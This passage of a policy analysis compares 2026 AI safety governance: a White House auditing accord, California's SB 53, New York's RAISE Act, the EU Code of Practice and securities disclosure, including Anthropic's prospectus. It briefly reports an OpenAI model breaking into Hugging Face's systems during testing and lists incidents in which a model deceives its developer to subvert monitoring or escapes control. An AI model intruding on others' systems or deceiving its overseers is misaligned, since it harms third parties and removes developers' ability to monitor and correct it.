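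The companies must therefore hire their auditors at least a month before the deadline for the standards they will be audited against. This could help if the auditors make the standards more precise, but a company could also settle the scope and price of the audit before anyone knows how much there is to check. The board committee might meet with the standards barely finished and no audit results to discuss because, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for completing their work.

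The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September, it was to assess whether the company's controls were working. Now the companies will form the team and hire the auditor "to monitor model safety", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Monitoring is continuous work that a company would normally do itself, while an auditor examines that work from outside. If the auditor helped run the monitoring and then judged whether it was good enough, it would be auditing its own work.

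"Minimum internal standards" is also ambiguous. It could mean one minimum that all six companies share or a separate one that each company writes for itself, and "internal" suggests the second. But the signatories agreed in September to meet regularly and develop standards together, and three of them are also planning the new standards authority. That work may produce a shared text, though not necessarily by the end of January.

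### Publication, auditors and breaches

The accord does not require companies to publish their standards or their audit results. Under the December schedule, they must only "announce" the roadmap for their controls, which describes what they plan to do. The accord's four layers are meant to give customers and the public confidence that the technology operates as intended, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which follows the text closely. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also stressed public confidence at the signing. But the public cannot get much confidence from an audit if it never learns the result.

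Companies could publish their audit results voluntarily, and those with good results have a reason to. Readers might then draw conclusions about the companies that stay silent, but this only works if they know that an audit has finished. Without a completion date, a company with a bad result can keep saying that the work is still under way, and nobody outside can tell it apart from a company whose auditor is slow.

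The company may choose almost anyone to carry out the audit. The text allows an "auditor or evaluator" but sets no qualifications and doesn't define independence. The company could choose an accounting firm, a security company or a nonprofit such as METR, and these would do very different work.

There is also no penalty for a breach, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that this applies even to missing the new dates. In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) recounts in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The accord gives it no specific power to enforce that warning, but its members have powers of their own. One of its leaders, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*, is the chairman of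 the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely announced that it had hired an auditor would run a legal risk, probably a much greater one than a company that admitted it had not.

| | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Publish a framework with thresholds and mitigations; do not develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | Run internal controls on frontier models, have others check them and fix what they find |
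| Audience | The public, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information; trusted actors for further detail, "as appropriate" | The board committee for audit reports; the public only for the control roadmap |
| Checker | The company itself; it must explain whether and how outsiders take part | An internal team, an auditor or evaluator that the company hires, and the board committee |
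| Sanction | None | None; Trump calls the accord "morally binding" |

### Should AI companies police themselves?

Trump told reporters that AI companies should do the checking themselves. The signed text makes each company responsible for the safety of what it develops and for earning the trust of customers and the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

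One advantage of this voluntary approach is speed. If the companies meet the first deadline, all six will have an external auditor about three months after signing, and Congress rarely passes a complicated law in that time. The accord also partly addresses Anthropic's stated reason for abandoning the pause, since competitors who take on the same burdens together have less to fear from each other. It leaves room for regulation too. The signatories accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering giving the agreement legal force. If it does, lawmakers could learn from the first audits which checks are practical. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the December meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement.

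The case against the accord is that it doesn't penalize a company for breaking a promise that becomes expensive. Suppose an auditor told a signatory that it needed to monitor its models as widely as OpenAI now does, which takes a great deal of computing power. The signatory's board committee would have to choose between a large bill and a gap that no customer, competitor or regulator knew about. Some boards would pay. A board that refused would face no penalty under the accord, and its competitors couldn't know that they were bearing a cost it had avoided. Bengio's remark about Seoul also applies to the accord, which has better checks than the Seoul commitments but is no more enforceable. The delays in testing after Bletchley also show that companies can fall behind on a voluntary promise without openly refusing to keep it.

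The administration's secrecy about its rules makes it harder to rely on the government as a substitute for public scrutiny. In August 2026, the administration met with the leading AI companies to try to end confusion about the regulation of frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that it was not making its rules public, which displeased smaller AI companies. Unless the rules are published, small developers cannot follow them and the public cannot tell whether the government is enforcing them.

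Self-policing is therefore a reasonable way to start audits quickly, but much weaker as a permanent arrangement. The signatories could make it more credible without waiting for a law. Each could name its auditor, publish the audit's criteria and deadline, and promise in advance to release the auditor's conclusion whatever it is. No company would have to publish its control list to do this, and one that missed its deadline would at least have to explain why.

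## What must companies disclose under AI safety laws?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model they release, and tell the state about serious incidents. The law gives legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily. But companies still decide what most of those promises are, and no inspector has the job of checking them.

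### Which companies and dangers SB 53 covers

The statute, which AGORA archives as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

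Most of the duties apply only to large developers. A startup with billions in investment but few sales could train a model as powerful as Anthropic's and have to publish only a basic notice about it. Outsiders can only estimate how much computing power a company has used, so they can't always tell whom the law covers. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify that a company meets them.

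The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. An attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs the model would apparently fall outside the definition, because a human is in charge. However, the law covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's voluntary policy does.

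### What companies must publish

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include risk thresholds and mitigations, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of internal deployment, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

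The most important requirement is that companies "comply with" their own frameworks. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignored its framework faced only criticism, but in California it has broken the law. Because a company can be penalized for breaking a strict promise, it also has a reason to promise less or to make vague promises that are hard to break. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection or specify where companies must put their thresholds. It requires a company only to describe how it incorporates public standards, so a company may be able to comply while adopting very little of them.

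When a frontier developer of any size releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must list the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report. A company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish a report, because the law counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it.

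Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published on December 19, 2025, covers cyberattacks, the four kinds of weapon named in the law, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic says much of the framework builds on practices it had followed for years. The framework describes the company's plans in much more detail than its conduct.

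| Subject | What a reader can learn | What the law lets Anthropic keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Which risks the company tests for and how it sorts models into tiers | Full test transcripts and any results that its public summaries leave out |
| Mitigations | Its general approach to reducing each risk | The control list and the records of when controls failed |
| Model weights | How it protects them, in outline | Access logs and the details of its defenses |
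| Incidents | How it plans to respond | The reports it files with the state |
| Internal deployment | How it assesses and manages the risk | The summaries of those assessments that it sends to the state |

Anthropic voluntarily publishes more than this, notably in its risk reports, which cover some internal deployment. But it could stop publishing them without violating SB 53, as long as it still met the law's narrower requirements.

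### What only the state receives

A large developer sends the state's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office must limit access to employees who need the information, and Californians cannot obtain the summaries through a public records request. Officials can compare each summary with the last, but the company writes both the summaries and the assessments they are based on.

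All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
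- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the behavior.

This list does not cover the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt. That is a serious omission, because protecting weights is one of the main purposes of a company's security controls, and by the time anyone was injured, the state would have lost its chance of an early warning. In a June 2026 policy paper, Anthropic adopted a broader definition that counts any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is harmed.

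Members of the public can also report incidents. From 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature an annual report of anonymized, combined information. Because the law covers so few companies, the office may have to keep the report very general to avoid revealing whose incidents it describes.

### The redaction rule

A company may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53, but only where this is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

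Suppose a framework stated that three people must approve every copy of a model's weights and that an alarm sounds after a certain number of refused requests. The company could replace the number of requests with the note "alarm setting removed to protect cybersecurity". Readers would then know that an alarm exists and why they can't see its setting. If someone later stole the weights, the Attorney General could seek the full text and find out whether the missing passage described a real control. A company therefore takes a risk if it uses a redaction to hide an embarrassing gap.

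No official reviews a redaction when the company makes it, though, and the company doesn't have to send the state the full text. Under the Seoul commitments, companies were supposed to weigh commercial secrecy against the benefit to society. SB 53 has no such test, so a company may redact a trade secret, however useful it would be to the public, if the redaction is necessary to protect it. But SB 53 requires the company to explain the redaction to readers, which the Seoul commitments didn't.

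Vagueness is a bigger problem than redaction. The redaction rule applies only to text that a company has written and then removed. A company that writes only "we limit access to model weights" has no redactions to justify and no removed text to keep. That sentence may satisfy the law, which requires only a description of the company's approach. An honest company that drafts a detailed framework and marks what it cuts may therefore look more secretive than one that never wrote the details down.

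### Misleading statements and outside audits

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. Because the ban isn't limited to documents the law requires, it appears to cover blog posts, interviews and voluntary policies too. The law makes an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive who sincerely repeats a claim that nobody checked may not be protected.

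The ban works best on statements of fact, such as a claim to monitor every training run, which an investigator can check against the company's records. It is less effective against judgments about whether safeguards are sufficient, and a promise about the future is not false merely because the company later changes its mind. Disputes over wording also remain, as with GPT‑5.3‑Codex. The ban does not cover false claims about ordinary harms, such as a chatbot's effect on children, although consumer protection law may. Securities law regulates similar statements to protect investors.

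SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and disclose the extent to which they were involved in assessing each new model, but it could lawfully answer that they weren't involved at all. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that Newsom had signed new bills relating to independent audits by mid-September 2026.

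### Whistleblowers and penalties

Without an auditor, employees are most likely to discover that a company has broken its framework. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to a journalist.

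Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Covered employees have strong protection against retaliation. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

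But SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who maintains computing clusters and notices that some training runs go unmonitored might not qualify. "Illusion" is too strong, because SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, under which any employee may report a violation of SB 53. The remaining gap is for employees who report dangers that are not illegal, and there may be many such dangers when a company writes its own rules.

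A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its framework, misleads the public, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Even for the smallest company in this group, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the amount alone is unlikely to change an expensive decision. Several violations could add up, though, and a public finding of dishonesty might hurt a company more than the fine. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

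### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments made the law less strict and brought it closer to SB 53. Companies must publish safety plans and transparency reports, and report incidents within 72 hours. The final version has no whistleblower protections and drops the outside audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

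New York does add a regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will administer the law and can write rules under it. Large developers will pay for the oversight. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the office and the state's Attorney General will each enforce parts of the law. The office could matter more than the statute's wording, because if it specified what a safety plan must contain, companies would find it harder to satisfy the law with vague descriptions.

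The European Union relies much more on its regulator. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company can show that it meets these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it meets the duties in another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

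Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office their full framework within five business days of adopting it. By the time they release a model, they must normally also give the office a report on its risks and safeguards, without redactions unless national security law requires them. METR (2025) published a sample framework that draws mainly on the chapter. It includes sections on how a company decides whether to accept a risk and when it expects its models to reach higher tiers of danger. Both would help a regulator question a company before a release.

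The European public is entitled to see less than the AI Office is. Signatories publish summaries of the two documents only where, and to the extent, necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The public therefore has a firmer right to see a framework in California, but European officials have a firmer right to see what the company left out of the published version. The European arrangement is better for checking a security control that would be unsafe to publish, provided that officials have the time and expertise to examine it, which citizens have to take on trust.

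The code also goes further on outside evaluation. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. The evaluators don't audit all of the company's internal controls. Signatories must report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

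| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | The framework, with any redactions, and a report on each released model | Safety plans and transparency reports | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What the regulator also sees | Summaries of internal risk assessments; incident reports | Incident reports | The full framework and model reports; incident reports |
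| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to people | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Outside assessment | Optional, but the company must disclose its extent | Not required | Independent tests of the model, with exceptions |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

The potential fines also differ greatly. In *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, carried by Mondaq, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine put New York's maximum at $1 million per violation and $3 million for repeat violations, before the final amendments. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

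### Enforcement so far

The first major test of SB 53 showed how narrow its definitions are. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The law's list of critical safety incidents helps explain the gap. When a model breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone or causing catastrophic damage, the developer has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

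California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, nevertheless opened a formal investigation of the incident in September 2026. At the end of that month, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena seeks more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Bonta's team is also "looking very closely" at Anthropic, Cheng (2026) reports in *Rob Bonta*.

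A subpoena compels a company to provide information and is not a finding that it broke the law. Bonta could still examine OpenAI's conduct under SB 53 even though the break-in was not a reportable incident. If OpenAI's legal framework promised monitoring that the company failed to carry out, that failure could itself be a violation. The case also shows how much enforcement depends on luck. The break-in had a victim outside OpenAI and became public, which gave the Attorney General a reason to ask questions. An unmonitored training run that caused no trouble would probably have attracted no attention.

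The RAISE Act has no enforcement record because it isn't yet in force. In Europe, the Commission gained the power to fine general-purpose model developers on August 2, 2026, and models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had this power for only four months, which is too short a time to judge whether the AI Office critically reads the fuller documents it receives or just files them.

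### Federal efforts to override state law

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and companies have long complained about having to follow different rules in each state. Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where it is preempted. In December 2025, according to Mondaq, Trump signed an executive order that suggested several ways to challenge state AI laws, including claims that they interfere with interstate commerce or violate the right to free speech. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however, so opponents would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

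In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft House bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the leading developers would have undergone an audit every six months. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). One safety group thought the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI.

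The following month, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. Trahan is one of its five original cosponsors. The bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to the summary quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One stated aim is to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

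The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, one of dozens on AI that members of Congress had introduced by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). SB 53 stays in force unless Congress or a court overrides it. The FRONTIER Act would add the independent audit that California and New York left out, but its uniform standards could prevent states from demanding anything stronger later. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile for people who want to verify companies' claims depends on who chooses the auditor, what criteria the auditor applies and whether the public sees the result.

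### Does disclosure verify anything?

The most direct criticism of SB 53 is that it requires companies to disclose what they intend to do but not to prove that they do it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* measures the law against ten principles on a four-level scale and finds that it doesn't fully meet any of them. The law scores "partial" on transparency, security and cooperation, and only "vague" on accountability, partly because it doesn't require independent audits. The analysis concludes that the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, whereas SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

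Some of the low scores have little to do with catastrophic risk. The law gets a zero for data stewardship, for example, because it has no rules on where training data comes from or who owns it. The central phrase also understates the law, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their test results as well as their plans, and to follow those plans. But the analysis is right about verification. As Americans for Responsible Innovation point out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), there is no systematic way to find out whether a company is complying. The state has to rely on the media, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

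Supporters of disclosure argue that governments don't yet know enough to write good technical rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call this an evidence dilemma, because premature rules could entrench ineffective policies but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. They defend California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while trusting companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own controls. Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services. Nevertheless, the paper argues that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

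There is also a political argument for starting with disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which examined American and international rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. The Stanford analysis acknowledges that SB 1047, with its mandatory audits and dedicated regulator, would have scored higher but was politically rejected. A weak law can provide evidence for a stronger one or give legislators an excuse to move on, and the record so far doesn't show which effect will be greater.

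Disclosure laws seem to get companies to write more down. As American and European deadlines approached, five large developers published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). But the institute found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-makers. Better documents make it easier to catch a company that breaks its commitments, but only if someone compares them with what the company does.

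Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and argued that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. The law can do this only for commitments in the framework it covers. Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, was in its voluntary policy. Companies can still limit their legal documents to their safest promises and keep the boldest ones in voluntary documents. By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded that transparency alone was not enough.

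California's law already requires companies to keep the full text of whatever they redact. A modest amendment could allow the state, or an evaluator it appoints, to read a sample of these texts every year and compare them with the companies' records. The public would learn whether the redactions were justified and whether the controls they covered were in use, without seeing the sensitive details.

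## Could securities-style disclosure make safety claims reliable?

American public companies publish claims about their finances and keep the controls behind those claims private. At the larger companies, an outside auditor tests the controls under public supervision. AI safety has no equivalent arrangement. However, Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so a frontier developer now describes its safety work under securities law.

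### What companies must tell investors

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement with the SEC. Most of this is the prospectus, which contains audited accounts, a description of the business and a section on risk factors that could make the investment lose value. The company may start with a confidential draft, as Anthropic (2026) did on June 1. It must publish the statement and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. SEC staff read the drafts and send written questions, which they later publish with the company's answers, but they don't inspect the company. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

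What a company must include usually depends on materiality. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts weigh both how probable it is and how much it would probably affect the company. After listing, the company files quarterly and annual reports, and must report certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, within four business days. But it has no general duty to announce every material fact at once, and a model's escape from a test environment is not one of those events.

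If a registration statement was materially misleading when it took effect, people who bought the shares can sue to recover their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably, which gives them a reason to question the company's claims beforehand. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. That is roughly the most that buyers could recover in theory, and about 80,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. A real award would be far smaller, because buyers can't recover losses that had other causes. For statements in later reports, investors must generally prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless.

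Companies must also file their important contracts as exhibits. They may redact a term without asking permission if it is immaterial and they treat it as confidential. They must mark each redaction, and SEC staff can demand the full text and make them restore the redacted terms. This is stricter than SB 53's rule on trade secrets, because a term that matters to investors has to stay in.

### How Sarbanes-Oxley tests private controls

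Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. The act deals with the controls that produce a company's financial figures, and it works in five steps:

1. Managers set up controls over financial reporting and document them. One might be a rule that two people must approve any large payment.
2. Each quarter, the chief executive and the chief financial officer personally certify that, to their knowledge, the company's report contains no materially untrue statement. They also certify that they have told the auditor about serious weaknesses in the controls.
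3. Once a year, managers assess the controls against a recognized framework and publish their conclusion.
4. At larger companies, an outside auditor also tests the controls and publishes an opinion.
5. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress created, sets the rules for these audits and inspects the auditors' work. The SEC supervises the board.

Suppose an auditor samples 40 large payments and finds three with only one approval. The auditor then checks whether another control would have caught a false payment. If there is a reasonable possibility of a material error getting through, the company has a "material weakness". It must disclose the weakness and may not call its controls effective. Investors learn that payment approvals are unreliable, but they never see the list of controls.

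An auditor of this kind also looks for missing controls by listing the ways the accounts could go wrong and checking that the company has something in place to stop each one. The White House accord's "as intended" test lacks this step. At OpenAI, such an auditor would have listed "a model attacks another company during testing" as a possible failure, and then found no monitoring of the model that broke into Hugging Face.

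| | Financial reporting | AI safety in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Accounting rules from an independent board | Mostly the company's own framework |
| Personal responsibility | Two top executives certify each report | No federal duty to certify anything |
| Outside test | An auditor whose work a public board inspects | Under the White House accord, an auditor or evaluator of the company's choice |
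| A serious weakness | The company must publish it | The company usually decides whether to publish it |
| False statements | Investors can sue; executives who willfully certify false reports face up to 20 years in prison | California can seek up to $1 million per violation |

In 2023, the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in about 46% of the audits reviewed. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors deliberately pick many risky ones, but 46% is still a poor result for a profession that has worked under the act for two decades. People know the figure only because the board inspects auditors, and nobody does that for AI evaluators.

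Securities law's internal-control requirements do not cover an AI company's safety controls just because the company is listed. The SEC tried to stretch the law in a similar way when it sued SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to enter government networks. It argued that weak cybersecurity was a failure of the company's internal accounting controls. In July 2024 a federal judge rejected that theory because the phrase refers to financial accounting, but let the SEC pursue a claim that a security statement on SolarWinds' website had misled investors. The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025. On the judge's reasoning, a false safety claim on a developer's website could count as securities fraud, but Congress would have to pass a new law before anyone could demand an audit of the controls behind it.

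### The SEC's cybersecurity rules

Cybersecurity disclosure is the closest precedent for AI safety disclosure because companies have to describe their defenses without helping attackers. Rules the SEC adopted in July 2023 added cybersecurity information to two existing kinds of report, according to RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules*. In its annual report, a listed company describes how it manages cybersecurity risk and who oversees it. If it suffers a material incident, it must report the nature, scope, timing and likely effects within four business days.

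The four days run from when the company decides the incident is material, not from when it discovers the break-in. It must make the decision "without unreasonable delay", but a complicated investigation can still take weeks. The company may leave out technical details that would hinder its response. The US Attorney General can also delay a report that would put national security or public safety at substantial risk, initially for up to 30 days. In 2024 the Justice Department twice allowed AT&T to delay disclosing the theft of call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers. AT&T learned of the theft in April and told the public in July.

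The rules still apply, although industry groups want to weaken them. *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*, an online guide, lists the incident report and the annual description as current requirements. Banking and securities groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to drop the four-day incident report. Industry groups were still asking for changes nearly a year later, in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026).

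The rules partly fill the gap that SB 53 leaves when someone steals a model's weights but nobody is hurt. Anthropic, now a listed company, would have to report such a theft to investors if it was material, which it very probably would be because the company's business is its models. Alphabet, Google's much larger parent, could more easily conclude that a similar theft was immaterial. The rules are also of little use when a company's model attacks someone else. They cover incidents that endanger the company's own systems and information, so a listed developer whose model broke into another firm might have nothing to report.

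### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26, 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Because a prospectus is meant to inform investors, Anthropic explained how this could hurt its business through safety incidents, regulation and a damaged reputation.

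The most informative safety disclosure came in a paragraph that Anthropic revised twice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its rate of development until afterward. On November 2, it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until after the event, which told readers of a past failure that the first version had left out. Some American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to look for sentences like the original one, though something else may have prompted this change.

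The November 2 version also contained a warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" one of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. This threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and it has three conditions. Anthropic's models must improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline pace. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, since more staff or computing power could also cause it. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

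On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had not based the decision on observations of its current models. The policy allows this because the company only has to "observe or expect" the doubling. This rule is sensible because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research responsible is finished, and a company that waited for the scores would strengthen its protections too late. On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall direction.

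A forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than an observation. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had just assessed the same question with inside access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Investors who rely on a company's accounts also have to accept a conclusion without seeing all the evidence, but a supervised auditor has tested those accounts. No auditor had to test Anthropic's forecast before it went into the prospectus.

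Securities law did make the news public. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only the company's safety publications would have missed the news. Anthropic added that it was still "evaluating the implications". Outsiders can now ask whether it has started the measures its policy plans for this stage, which include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behavior by employees and models.

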